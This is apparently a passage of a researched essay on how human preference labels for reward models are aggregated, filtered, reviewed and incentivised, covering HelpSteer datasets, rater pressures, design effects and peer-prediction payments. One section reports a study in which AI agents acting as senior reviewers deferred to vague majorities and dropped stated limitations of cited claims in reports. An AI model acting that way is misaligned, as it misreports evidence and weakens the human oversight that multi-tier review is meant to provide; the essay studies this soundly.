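A wins 68% of the time. If the raters had flipped coins, A would win half the time, but recorded agreement would still be 100%. After this kind of selection, the agreement rate doesn't measure how careful or like-minded the raters were.

The rule picks the same winner as a majority vote among five raters. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyzes how majority votes affect training. In its basic model, m people label each example, all following the same pattern with some random error. A model trained on every label learns the pattern and predicts the right probabilities. A model trained on majority votes also learns the pattern's direction, but overstates its strength by a factor that grows like √m, so quadrupling the number of people roughly doubles the exaggeration. In the landlord example, a vote among five raises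 the score difference from 0.41 to 0.77.

Cheng and colleagues also give a reason to prefer majority votes. If the assumed formula for people's errors is wrong, a model trained on every label can stop getting more precise as more people are added, while one trained on majority votes keeps improving. But in their experiments on two real datasets and a partly simulated one, using every label gave better probabilities and fewer classification errors. Their theory concerns yes-or-no labels in general and assumes that people share one rule, which may not hold for preferences.

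Zhang and colleagues' comparison of reward models shows a similar exaggeration with preference labels. On MultiPref pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, a Bradley–Terry model trained on combined labels gave its favored answer an average 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for a model trained on every label. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. The gaps were smaller on HelpSteer2. Yet the models trained on combined labels predicted raters' choices slightly better, by 1.5 percentage points on MultiPref and 0.5 on HelpSteer2, so a lab that checked only accuracy would have no reason to stop combining labels.

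A lab that has the individual labels can train on the share of votes for each response, called a soft label, instead of a single winner. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this with MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, counting each tie as half a vote for both sides. With a soft label of 0.6 for A, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a score difference of 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% preference for A. If a vendor keeps only the three matching labels out of five, the soft label becomes 1, because it is calculated from the remaining labels.

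### What the makers of HelpSteer kept and dropped

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps in a dataset that the chipmaker NVIDIA built with Scale AI. Three raters scored each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points on the five-point scale, two more raters scored it, and the project kept the scores of the three who agreed most. Scale AI put each annotation through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks, and removed annotations from raters whom it considered "untrusted" or whose agreement with others was consistently low. Finally, the researchers dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points.

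Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 before the last step and 0.791 after it. The first increase has several causes. Some labels were discarded, and NVIDIA and Scale AI also clarified how the guidelines applied to edge cases, which may have led raters to judge more alike. The published figures don't separate these effects. The second increase came entirely from dropping samples.

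The project excluded about half of all annotations. The two numerical rules account for only part of this. An average of 3.41 people annotated each sample, so keeping three annotations each for 90% of the samples would discard about 21% of the annotations. If that average counts everyone who took part, other filtering by Scale AI and NVIDIA must account for the other exclusions.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can differ because of taste as well as misunderstanding, and chose the two-point limit as a compromise. They filtered because their early experiments suggested agreement was crucial for training. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, while one trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per answer, scored 66.1%. HelpSteer2 also had different requests and answers from stronger models, so the gap can't be due to filtering alone. RewardBench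 has one correct choice per item, so it doesn't test what a model does when people disagree.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* gives a clearer before-and-after comparison because it reports agreement on the raw labels. Three to five raters compared two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Weighted kappa on these raw labels was 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three spanned more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. In their example, raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3. The three closest labels are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they dropped the pair. They also excluded pairs whose average label rounded to zero, 22% of those left, and kappa rose to 0.878.

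Together, these two filters remove every pair on which the kept labels favor different answers, so the labels left for training can differ only in strength. On a scale without a zero, opposite choices can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, and any mix of those among three labels has an average that rounds to zero. But the discarded labels may have favored the other answer. If five raters gave −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the rule would keep 1, 2 and 2, and the pair would enter the training set as a clear preference for the second answer.

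Wang and colleagues conclude that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement. But selecting labels for their similarity raises agreement whether the discarded raters were careless or just had a different opinion. The researchers also excluded near-zero pairs, which they considered low-confidence and likely to add noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, many of those pairs would have trained the reward model to give the two answers similar scores.

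In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied much the same rules to more than 40,000 pairs, including programming tasks and 13 languages besides English. They excluded a pair if any rater found neither answer valid, or if the three closest labels spanned more than two points. They took a wide span to mean that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. The public dataset includes pairs whose labels average zero, but the researchers left them out when training reward models. Weighted kappa for the released data was 0.890, which the researchers attribute to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers and high-disagreement pairs.

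A kappa calculated after filtering describes only the cases that passed the filter. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) criticizes earlier work on student writing for removing sentences without majority agreement before reporting how well raters agreed. The practice is common with preference labels too. Ghafouri and colleagues write in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that RLHF projects filter out high-disagreement items or give them less weight.

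HelpSteer3 also gives tentative evidence that vendors can affect how strong labels are. Scale AI's raters mostly gave firm preferences, while raters from Translated, which handled the multilingual part, hedged more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual requests may have been easier, which would make the answers closer in quality.

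### Removing raters who disagree

Scale AI's removal of low-agreement raters from HelpSteer2 is also a form of selection, but it selects raters instead of labels. In the landlord example, suppose each rater always prefers the same answer, and a filter removes 10% of the raters, all of whom prefer B. The share of raters who prefer A rises from 0.60 to 0.67, and the score difference rises from 0.41 to 0.69.

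Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether such filters remove the right people. One dataset contains safety ratings of 350 items by 123 people, 19 of whom earlier quality checks had identified as spammers. The other contains answers from 207 crowd workers, 40 of them known spammers, to 16 survey questions about their work. Neither dataset contains preference labels. The researchers ranked the raters by three measures of reliability, including average agreement with everyone else, and removed those at the bottom.

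On the survey, no method at any cut-off classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer. On the safety ratings, two of the methods did better than that assumption, and they worked best when they removed only the lowest 2–4% of raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5%. Beyond that, every method moved the average labels further from those of the genuine raters, and generally also reduced the variety of opinions.

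The filters failed partly because they are designed to detect erratic behavior. Most spammers had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always clicks the most common answer can often agree with other raters, so an agreement filter may keep that person and remove a careful dissenter.

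## How does one reviewer's reading of the guidelines reach many raters?

When a reviewer overwrites a label, only that label changes. If the reviewer also explains why, the rater may apply the same reasoning to every later item. A team lead who answers a question in a group chat may change how a whole team judges. The lab then receives many labels that look like separate opinions but partly reflect one person's reading of the guidelines.

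### Inside two labeling companies

In June and July 2019, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang studied how meanings spread through two labeling companies (*Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, 2020). The workers labeled images, for example by outlining damage on photographs of cars, so the findings apply to preference labels only by analogy.

One company, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighborhoods. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East. The researchers spent several weeks observing the work and conducted 24 interviews. Some of these were with managers at larger labeling companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and with staff at a Berlin company that uses labeled images.

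Both companies had at least two layers of control above the raters: reviewers, and quality-assurance analysts above them. Some companies put team leaders, technical leaders and project managers in between. A reviewer in Buenos Aires, whom the researchers call Elisabeth, said that raters took questions to the reviewer, the reviewer asked the team leader, and the team leader asked quality assurance. If nobody there knew, someone asked a contact at the client, who had the final say.

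On the car project in Sofia, a rater named Ali held most of these roles. He chose the five other raters and translated the founder's briefing into Arabic for those who knew little English. He watched them try the task, answered their questions on Slack, and reviewed their pictures every day. If he was unhappy with their outlines, or if their labels were inconsistent, he called them into the office and worked with them for a few hours. Eva, the founder, considered these "alignment meetings" important because she thought most problems came from different interpretations, not laziness. She described the aim as "the standardization of everyone's understanding". The client had supplied step-by-step instructions with example pictures, which left less room for Ali's own interpretation. But he didn't know what the client wanted the pictures for, so he couldn't use their purpose to settle doubtful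 cases.

Corrections from above could also change what people believed. On an earlier project, Elisabeth felt certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She then concluded that she had been wrong all along, although the client's instructions had seemed clear to her.

The researchers saw one project in which the raters had more influence. A prospective client in Argentina wanted the team to count vehicles entering a gas station and to devise its own categories. Raters suggested new categories, such as pick-ups and SUVs, and the team leader and a quality-assurance analyst approved them. But the analyst said the team still tried to guess what the client would value most.

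At both companies, workers took doubts to their superiors more often than to each other. Miceli and colleagues interpret this as clients and managers using their power to impose meanings that workers come to see as obvious. They also report that the hierarchy helped workers by giving them direction. Deadlines were short, and several people found their work easier with clear instructions and fewer categories. The gas station team felt overwhelmed without them.

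Raters may ask few questions even when the guidelines are unclear. In another project in Sofia, raters had to assign an age group, a sex and an ethnicity to faces in photographs. Ali thought the project was easy to manage because nobody had asked him anything.

The researchers chose companies with traditional management because they expected decisions to be easier to trace there than on crowdsourcing platforms. Upward escalation may therefore be less common elsewhere, though the managers they interviewed at other companies described similar layers. Observation and interviews can show the routes a reading takes, but not how many labels each route changes.

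### From one correction to a whole project

To compare the routes, suppose a project has 200 raters who each label 50 preference pairs, for a total of 10,000 labels on 10,000 different pairs. Ten reviewers each check the work of 20 raters, or 1,000 labels. Every pair poses the same choice between concision and completeness as the message to the landlord.

A reviewer who favors completeness can change up to 1,000 labels by overwriting them one at a time. The raters may never find out, so their initial labels on later tasks could still reflect their own readings of the guidelines.

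If a reviewer returns an item with the rework comment "prefer the more complete answer", the rater may apply it to all their later labels. A rater whom the reviewer also grades has more reason to do so. If the rater does apply it, the reviewer has less to correct from then on, and a comparison of first labels with delivered labels would show that the two people agree, but not that the reviewer had taught the rater what to choose.

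Sometimes feedback reaches raters through one person. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed 47 people for about a year as they created conversations for chatbots that look up documents before answering. Seven internal workers could ask the researchers questions and get immediate, personal replies. For the 40 external workers, the researchers sent feedback in batches to an intermediary, who could decide how to pass it on. The researchers met the intermediary every week and could notice misunderstandings then, but the 40 workers still depended on one person's version of what the researchers wanted.

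Preference projects can have the same gap. For *InterMT* (2025), a preference dataset of conversations that mix text and images, the researchers gave detailed guidelines to a labeling company that managed the whole process, and they did not deal directly with the raters. In such an arrangement, a team lead at the vendor could settle an ambiguity without the researchers learning that it existed.

At Translated, one of the two vendors for HelpSteer3, raters can appeal bad reviews and ratings through a documented process, according to Wang and colleagues. A successful appeal could stop a reviewer's reading of the guidelines from spreading to that rater's later work. But the rater has to be confident enough to object, and Elisabeth's reaction suggests that some people would assume the mistake was theirs.

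An answer posted in a chat channel can affect the labels of every rater who reads it. In the assumed project, a reviewer's answer to a group of 20 raters could affect up to 1,000 labels, and a team lead's answer to all 200 raters could affect all 10,000. If the lead rules in favor of completeness after the raters have finished 3,000 labels, the delivered dataset will contain two standards unless someone revisits the early work. Public answers at least give every rater the same rule and let other raters challenge it, whereas private answers from reviewers may leave ten groups with ten different rules.

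### What calibration sessions change

In a calibration session, raters usually judge the same items separately and then discuss their differences. Agreement often rises afterwards, sometimes by a lot. Three recent examples, all of which measured agreement with kappa, involve expert judgments and emotion labels rather than preference labels.

For *SciEval* (2026), raters assessed science teaching materials for schools. At first, their ratings matched 61% of the time, with a kappa of 0.227. One senior researcher then led two meetings in which the raters reviewed disagreements and clarified the boundaries between ratings. Afterwards, their ratings matched 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.724.

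The gain was smaller for *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), in which raters labeled emotions in the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease. Kappa rose from 0.094 for the first batch of recordings to 0.313 for the second, after a workshop settled ambiguous cases. Because the batches contained different recordings, the second may also have been easier to label.

*You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025) shows that agreement can also fall temporarily during calibration. Two people sorted remarks from supportive conversations into nine categories related to psychological defense mechanisms. After each of four rounds, they met to discuss disagreements and update their written codebook. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.496 to 0.426 after the researchers introduced a simplified procedure, then rose to 0.642 and 0.667. It was 0.639 when the two labeled the full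 dataset independently, so most of the gain lasted.

These increases in kappa show that people judged more alike. This could happen because someone persuaded the others with evidence they had missed, or because the group adopted the reading of its most senior member. Comparing everyone's labels from before and after the meeting would help distinguish the two. If the others consistently moved toward the senior member's earlier labels, even on items where that person had offered no new evidence, deference would be the more likely explanation.

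Written guidelines may not record how a group of raters agreed to interpret them. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) describes three raters who scored conversations with voice assistants on eight qualities. After scoring five sessions separately, they met with a moderator, discussed where the rubric was ambiguous and agreed on how to interpret it. They left the descriptions in the rubric unchanged and kept only informal notes. They then scored 209 sessions using the agreed interpretation. Another team could have resolved the same ambiguities differently, and the difference would not have appeared in the rubric.

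### Worked examples and selected people

A worked example added to the guidelines lasts longer than a meeting and reaches people who weren't there. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of whether AI tutors are safe for students, provides three examples for each of its 11 risk categories: one clearly safe response, one clearly unsafe response and one borderline response, each with the correct label and the reasons for it. The clear examples show raters what the category means. Careful people might disagree about the borderline example, and whoever chooses its label settles the question for every rater. In the assumed project, an example that marked the longer message to the landlord as better could influence all 10,000 labels. A lab that read the current guidelines would see that example, but it wouldn't see a remark made in a meeting.

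A project can spread one reviewer's reading without changing anyone's mind by selecting raters who already share it. SafeTutors admitted raters to the main task only after they had matched at least 80% of its reference labels in a pilot round. In the part of DementiaBank-Emotion that used recordings of people without Alzheimer's, the share of speech in which each of four raters found an emotion ranged from 5% to 26%. The researchers ran no calibration workshop for this part because time was short, and they excluded one rater whose labels diverged from the others'.

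Chatbot developers have done this to different degrees. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one research team used a "super group" of raters who agreed strongly with experts. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose the values their chatbots learn, classes Meta's entrance tests for Llama 2 as screening for people who write example answers. It considers it unknown whether the tests also applied to people who compared answers.

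Anthropic took the opposite approach in its early work with preference labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* quotes the company's researchers saying in 2022 that they did not filter workers by agreement, apart from banning a few who produced very poor work. They chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the chatbot, and hoped that more varied data would be worth about as much as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Agreement among these raters was only about 63%, a drawback of this approach for a lab that wants consistent labels.

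Promotion can have a stronger effect than hiring because promoted raters check other people's work. Suppose that 60% of raters consistently favor concision and 40% consistently favor completeness. If the vendor picked ten reviewers at random, all ten would favor completeness with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. A lead who favors completeness and promotes only raters who pass a test based on the lead's own choices would get such a team almost every time, and might sincerely believe that the test measures skill. Miceli and colleagues interviewed several people who were both raters and reviewers or technical leaders, so raters do move into these roles, but the study doesn't describe agreement with a lead as the criterion.

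For preference labels, there is little direct evidence of how much any of these routes spreads one reviewer's reading of the guidelines to many raters, beyond Wang and colleagues' tentative suggestion about how Scale AI trained its HelpSteer3 raters.

### How much information the labels carry

Survey researchers can estimate how much such shared influence reduces the information in their data. One interviewer may question hundreds of people and affect their answers through tone, emphasis or explanations. Those answers are then more alike than answers collected by different interviewers, so each additional one adds less new information.

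University of Michigan's *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* defines the strength of this similarity as

ρ = variance between interviewers ÷ (variance between interviewers + variance within interviewers)

If ρ is 0, it makes no difference which interviewer asked the question. If ρ is 1, everyone questioned by the same interviewer gives the same answer. When each interviewer handles m people, the variance of the average answer increases by a factor that researchers call the design effect:

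design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The 1 in the design effect is the contribution of a single answer. The (m − 1)ρ is added because each answer shares its interviewer with m − 1 others and has a correlation of ρ with each of them. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would estimate the average equally well.

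The main source for applying this to interviewers is the statistician Leslie Kish's 1962 work. Wiggins (1990) reproduces his results in *A methodological investigation of non sampling error*. In one of Kish's studies, with 20 interviewers, ρ ranged from 0 to 0.07 across 46 questions. In another, with nine interviewers, it ranged from 0 to 0.05 across 48 questions. For questions about age and sex in the 1950 US census, ρ was never above 0.005. *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* credits Kish's 1965 work for the general formula, which applies to any group of similar answers.

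In the assumed labeling project, reviewers take the place of interviewers, and each handles m = 1,000 labels. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, so the effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ 50.95, or about 196. On whether concision or completeness matters more, the 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 196 independent ones. If the 10,000 labels split evenly, the 95% margin of error for the share favoring concision would be 7 percentage points, compared with 1 point for 10,000 independent labels.

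Even a ρ of 0.05 means that, when labels are split 50–50 overall, the share favoring concision typically varies by about 11 percentage points from one reviewer to another. Overwriting can easily cause larger differences. If half of all reviewers favored the short answer, half favored the long one, and all of them overwrote labels at r = 0.5 as in the earlier example, ρ would be about 0.25 and the 10,000 labels would count as about 40.

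Buying more labels barely helps, because they pass through the same ten reviewers:

| Labels | Reviewers | Labels per reviewer (m) | Design effect at ρ = 0.05 | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 50.95 | 196 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 100.95 | 198 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 500 | 25.95 | 385 |

With ten reviewers, the effective number cannot exceed 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200. Doubling the number of reviewers almost doubles the effective number. For surveys, *Considering interviewer and design effects* similarly suggests that hiring or training interviewers may be a better use of money than enlarging the sample. The University of Michigan's guide cautions that if the extra interviewers leave less money for training and supervision, they may differ more from one another, which raises ρ.

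### When the calculation applies

The formula describes the precision of an average across many labels. It can help a lab judge how strongly a set of labels favors concise answers, but not whether any particular label is right. Its basic form assumes that reviewers have similar workloads and that the vendor assigns items to them at random. If one reviewer handles legal questions and another handles recipes, differences between their labels may come from the items rather than the reviewers. Wiggins describes the same problem with interviewers who each work in a different area.

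The value of ρ depends on the question, so *separating interviewer and sampling point effects* (Schnell et al., 2005) advises calculating a design effect for each question separately. In a labeling project, ρ might be near zero when one answer is obviously broken and much higher when the guidelines don't cover the case. The assumed project's labels could be almost fully independent on other questions, so it did not necessarily waste 98% of its budget. If only a tenth of the pairs raised the disputed question, each reviewer would handle 100 of them, and the project's 1,000 labels on that question would count as 168 independent ones.

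A project with ten reviewers can't measure ρ precisely. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* examined nine surveys and found that estimates of ρ were unstable even with 30 to 40 interviewers. When results were combined across questions and surveys, the effects were somewhat smaller than earlier studies had reported, so a ρ of 0.05 is fairly high for an interviewer. But reviewers have more power over answers than interviewers do, because they can replace an answer outright.

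The largest difficulty is that reviewers influence each other, while the formula treats labels checked by different reviewers as independent. Wiggins notes that interviewers who share training or supervision can violate this assumption, and the University of Michigan's guide lists editors and supervisors as further sources of correlated answers. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) compares interviewers with the people who label data. Reviewers and team leads are closer to editors and supervisors.

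If labels from different reviewers have a correlation of c because everyone follows the same lead, the design effect becomes

1 + (m − 1)ρ + (n − m)c

where n is the total number of labels. With c = 0.02, it rises from 50.95 to 230.95 in the assumed project, and the effective number of labels falls from 196 to 43. Even if every label had its own reviewer, it could not rise above 50. And if all ten reviewers followed the lead's reading perfectly, a comparison between them would find no differences at all. The estimated ρ would be zero, and the lab might conclude that it had 10,000 independent labels.

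### When one model reviews the whole project

An automated reviewer can apply one reading to every label. Scale AI says its AI agents check the results of tasks such as ranking chatbot answers, which is a form of preference labeling. Software turns the project's specifications into checks. It then repeatedly rewrites the agents' instructions and tests them against a "calibration dataset of ideal examples", keeping the agents' judgments close to human standards. The system also produces reports on common types of error.

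Scale's agents could catch checkable faults more consistently than ten tired people. For a contested pair of responses, the outcome depends on who chose the ideal examples. If every example favors the more complete answer, the software will adjust the instructions until the agents favor it too, and they may then mark thousands of labels that favor concision as wrong. Scale requires the agents to perform as well as expert human reviewers, but if those experts all interpret the guidelines the same way, the agents would pass by reproducing that interpretation. Human experts review edge cases, which would help if the system identified contested pairs as edge cases. Scale doesn't say whether the agents can replace a rater's choice or only flag it.

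If one model replaced the ten reviewers in the assumed project, m would rise to 10,000 and, at ρ = 0.05, the effective number of labels would fall to about 20. That figure treats the model as one draw from a range of possible reviewers who would read the guidelines differently, and the project would have no second reviewer from which to estimate ρ. Running ten copies of the model with the same instructions wouldn't solve this. One advantage over a team of people is that the model's instructions are in writing, so the vendor can inspect the model's reading of the guidelines and change it for every label at once.

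A second AI reviewer above the first may not be much of a check. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested how eight AI models treat the work of those below them. The tests simulated institutions, not labeling. In one, an AI agent acting as a conference's area chair read a scientific paper, four reviews and the rebuttal, then recommended whether to accept the paper. A second agent, acting as program chair, received the recommendation and the same material, then made the decision.

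The researchers gave the agents three vague reviews that contradicted the real conference's decision and one specific review that supported it. The program chair sided with the vague majority 48% of the time. The reviews didn't cause all of this disagreement with the real decision, since agents that saw only the paper disagreed with it 31% of the time. Instructions to judge independently and overrule mere vote-counting reduced the 48% to 28%. But the program chair still agreed with the area chair in 891 of 939 cases under these instructions, compared with 933 of 944 under the basic ones. The second tier therefore changed very little, though this doesn't prove deference, because both agents could have reached the same view from the same documents.

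The same models handled checkable errors much better. When a lawyer's argument contradicted a fact in the court record, simulated judges repeated the error in only 2.9% of rulings. In a third test, agents with basic instructions wrote parliamentary reports that cited witnesses' claims. For 47% of the cited claims, they dropped both of the limitations attached to the claim, such as a small sample. Three people who labeled a sample of the reports put the rate between 14% and 85%, so the 47% figure depends on whose reading of the labeling rule Xie and colleagues use.

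If AI reviewers of preference labels behave similarly, they will catch many factual mistakes but side too readily with a majority that gives poor reasons. A second AI tier would then keep most of the first tier's decisions, including its reading of an ambiguous guideline.

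## Do raters report their own judgment when a reviewer grades it?

A rater's first label may not be their own opinion, although the calculations so far have assumed it is. Raters know that a reviewer will grade their work, and they can lose time, money or their job over a bad grade. A rater who prefers the short message to the landlord, but expects the reviewer to want the long one, therefore has a reason to choose the long one. If they do, their disagreement is never recorded, and the reviewer has nothing to overwrite.

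### What a rejected label costs the rater

*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that some labeling companies in India turn a reviewer's corrections directly into a grade. Between June and August 2022, Chandhiramowuli spent 160 hours in two offices of one company, sitting beside raters as they worked. The raters checked road signs for a mapping system, decided whether two online listings showed the same product, and corrected bills from shops without cashiers. None of this was preference labeling, though some of it also called for judgment.

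Whenever a reviewer changed a rater's verdict, the company recorded the original as an error. It calculated each rater's accuracy rate from these errors, then combined it with productivity and a "goodwill" score to give a performance grade from 1 to 4. Goodwill included how compliant the rater was and how often they asked for time off. The company counted each verdict as either right or wrong, so overruling a defensible choice lowered a rater's accuracy as much as correcting a mistake.

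Raters responded by avoiding difficult cases. One rater, Teju, couldn't tell whether a listing was for a movie or a video game, and neither could the colleagues she asked. A colleague, Ram, told her to skip the task because a drop in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues point out that raters' input was most valuable on ambiguous tasks like this one.

The company also had commercial reasons to want high accuracy. On the shop project, the client hadn't asked for reviewers, but the office checked every task at its own expense. It then showed the client a 99.5% accuracy figure and proposed that the client pay for dedicated reviewers.

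A rejected label can also mean unpaid work. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 raters in India, most of whom labeled images and video for the car industry. Reviewers checked every file, and raters had to redo rejected work the next morning. This rework didn't count towards the daily target, and all the raters said their employers didn't pay for extra hours. Pay rose only with promotion, typically to reviewer after about six months. If accuracy influences who gets promoted, a run of rejections can keep a rater's pay low for a long time.

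Explaining a decision didn't always help. One rater had a batch rejected because he hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the guidelines didn't mention. He objected that the difference was hard to see in some pictures and irrelevant in others, since a car wouldn't drive near grass behind a fence, but objecting only made him look lazy.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers people whose work is closer to preference labeling. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Some rated AI tools' answers, and others compared search results. The report lists "unclear evaluation metrics" among the ways these workers lack control over their work, but its summary gives no figure for how many have this problem.

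The summary does give figures for related pressures. 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. More than half of those given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. A vendor could therefore cut a rater's income by offering fewer tasks. The organizers recruited through social media and workers' networks, which may have attracted people with grievances, so these percentages may not hold for US data workers in general.

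Raters may also fear losing access to a project. The news site Bianet interviewed a communications specialist, under the name Victoria, who had worked on a contract for a leading AI lab. Her colleagues worried openly that a single poorly rated task could end their access. Team leads rarely answered questions about changing guidelines, and some wrote "Don't tag me!" on their profiles. Victoria's account is anonymous and doesn't establish how often the vendor removed anyone over a bad rating, but believing it could happen gives raters reason to be careful, even if they have never seen it happen.

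### When agreeing with the reviewer pays

Suppose a rater prefers A but thinks that the reviewer will accept only B with probability b, and otherwise will accept only A. A rejection costs the rater L. Reporting A then has an expected cost of bL, and reporting B has an expected cost of (1 − b)L, so switching to B saves

bL − (1 − b)L = (2b − 1)L

With b = 0.7 and L = $10, the saving is $4, so a rater reports B if recording their honest opinion is worth less than $4 to them.

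The $10 is assumed, but a rejection could plausibly cost a rater that much. It equals 40 minutes of unpaid rework at the US survey's median wage of $15 an hour, or a 1% chance of losing a project on which the rater expected to earn another $1,000.

A harsher penalty makes raters act on weaker suspicions. If honesty is worth $1 to a rater and a rejection costs $2, the rater switches to B only if b is above 0.75. If a rejection costs $10, the threshold falls to 0.55, and at $50 it is 0.51. Raters may switch even when they are wrong about the reviewer. A reviewer who would accept either answer can still receive mostly B, and will then have few chances to show raters that A is acceptable.

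Unclear standards can weaken this incentive. A rater who doesn't know what the reviewer wants puts b at about 0.5 and gains nothing by switching. If the reviewer then explains a rejection, b might rise to 0.9 and the saving from switching to $8. The explanation helps a conscientious rater understand the guidelines, but another rater can use it to give the answer the reviewer wants instead of their own.

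Some software also lets raters skip a task. Suppose skipping costs $4 in lost pay, and the rater cares only about money. With b = 0.7, reporting B has an expected cost of $3, so the rater reports B. With b = 0.5, either answer has an expected cost of $5, so the rater skips the pair. The rater misreports when the reviewer is predictable and skips when the reviewer isn't, which fits Ram's advice to Teju. Many of the skipped pairs would be ones the guidelines don't settle, which are often contested.

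Lenient or less frequent review reduces the incentive to misreport. If the reviewer accepts either answer half the time, the $4 saving falls to $2. If the reviewer checks one label in five, the saving falls to $0.80. However, a sampling rule that discards a rater's whole batch after too many errors raises L, which could cancel that reduction.

In the landlord example, 60% of raters prefer the short answer, A. If half of them report B to avoid rejection, the first labels will be 30% A and 70% B. A reviewer who overwrote half of the A labels would produce the same split, but the vendor could still find the original 60–40 split in its stored first labels. When raters conform in advance, the stored first labels are already 30–70, and no file contains the raters' real opinions. The reviewer might think the 70% confirms her reading of the guidelines.

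A rater whom the reviewer has persuaded would leave the same record as one who only conforms. The difference matters to a lab that wants to know what people prefer, because the persuaded rater now prefers B while the conforming one still prefers A. The two Indian studies and the US survey describe the pressures on raters, and Chandhiramowuli and colleagues saw a rater being told to skip a task to protect her score. These studies don't measure how often raters report preferences they don't hold, so the model shows only when conforming would benefit a rater.

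### Paying for honesty without a right answer

Economists and computer scientists have designed payments that reward honest reports when nobody knows the correct answer. Simply paying raters to match a colleague doesn't reward honesty on contested pairs. If 60% of colleagues choose A, a rater who prefers B will match 60% of the time by reporting A and 40% of the time by reporting B.

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays a rater according to how well the rater's label predicts a colleague's. It uses the fact that a person's own preference is evidence about other people's. Suppose that a pair is equally likely to be one on which 80% of raters prefer A or one on which 40% do. By Bayes' rule, a rater who prefers A should expect a colleague to prefer A with probability 2/3. A rater who prefers B should expect it with probability 1/2. The vendor treats a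 report of A as the forecast 2/3 and a report of B as the forecast 1/2, then pays

payment = S × (1 − (x − q)²)

Here q is the forecast, x is 1 if the colleague reports A and 0 if the colleague reports B, and S sets the size of the payments. The formula pays the most on average when the forecast matches what the rater believes. If colleagues are honest, raters therefore earn the most on average by reporting their real preference, even if they expect to be in the minority.

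But the reward for honesty is small, averaging S × (2/3 − 1/2)², or S/36, in this example. To outweigh the $4 that a rater could save by pleasing the reviewer, S would have to exceed $144. The rater would then earn between $80 and $128 per label. Even if the vendor subtracted a fixed $80 from every payment, it would still pay about $30 per label on average. It would be much cheaper for the vendor to reduce the amount a rater loses when a label is rejected.

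Peer prediction can also strengthen conformity. If every colleague reports B to please the same reviewer, a rater earns 0.75S for reporting B and 0.56S for reporting A. Raters could also agree to always report A, which would earn each of them 0.89S, compared with an average of 0.77S for reporting honestly. The vendor also has to know how opinions are distributed before it can set the forecasts.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's 2013 version doesn't require that knowledge. It rewards two raters for matching on the same pair and subtracts the rate at which their labels match on different pairs, so people who always click the first answer score zero. But suppose the answers appear in random order and everyone chooses the longer one because the reviewer likes long answers. The raters always match on the same pair and match half the time on different pairs, for a score of 0.5. If raters instead report their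 own preferences, and 60% always prefer the short answer while 40% always prefer the long one, the average score is 0.02. Those who prefer the long answer score −0.1, so the method would penalize them for reporting their own judgment.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, asks each rater for a label and for a prediction of how other raters will answer. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions. The label itself earns

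log( actual share giving that label ÷ predicted share giving that label )

If every rater predicts that 30% will choose B, and 40% do, then B scores log(0.4 ÷ 0.3), or 0.29. A scores log(0.6 ÷ 0.7), or −0.15, although more people chose it. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more widespread than others do, so they should expect their own answer to be more common than predicted, and expect to score higher by reporting it honestly.

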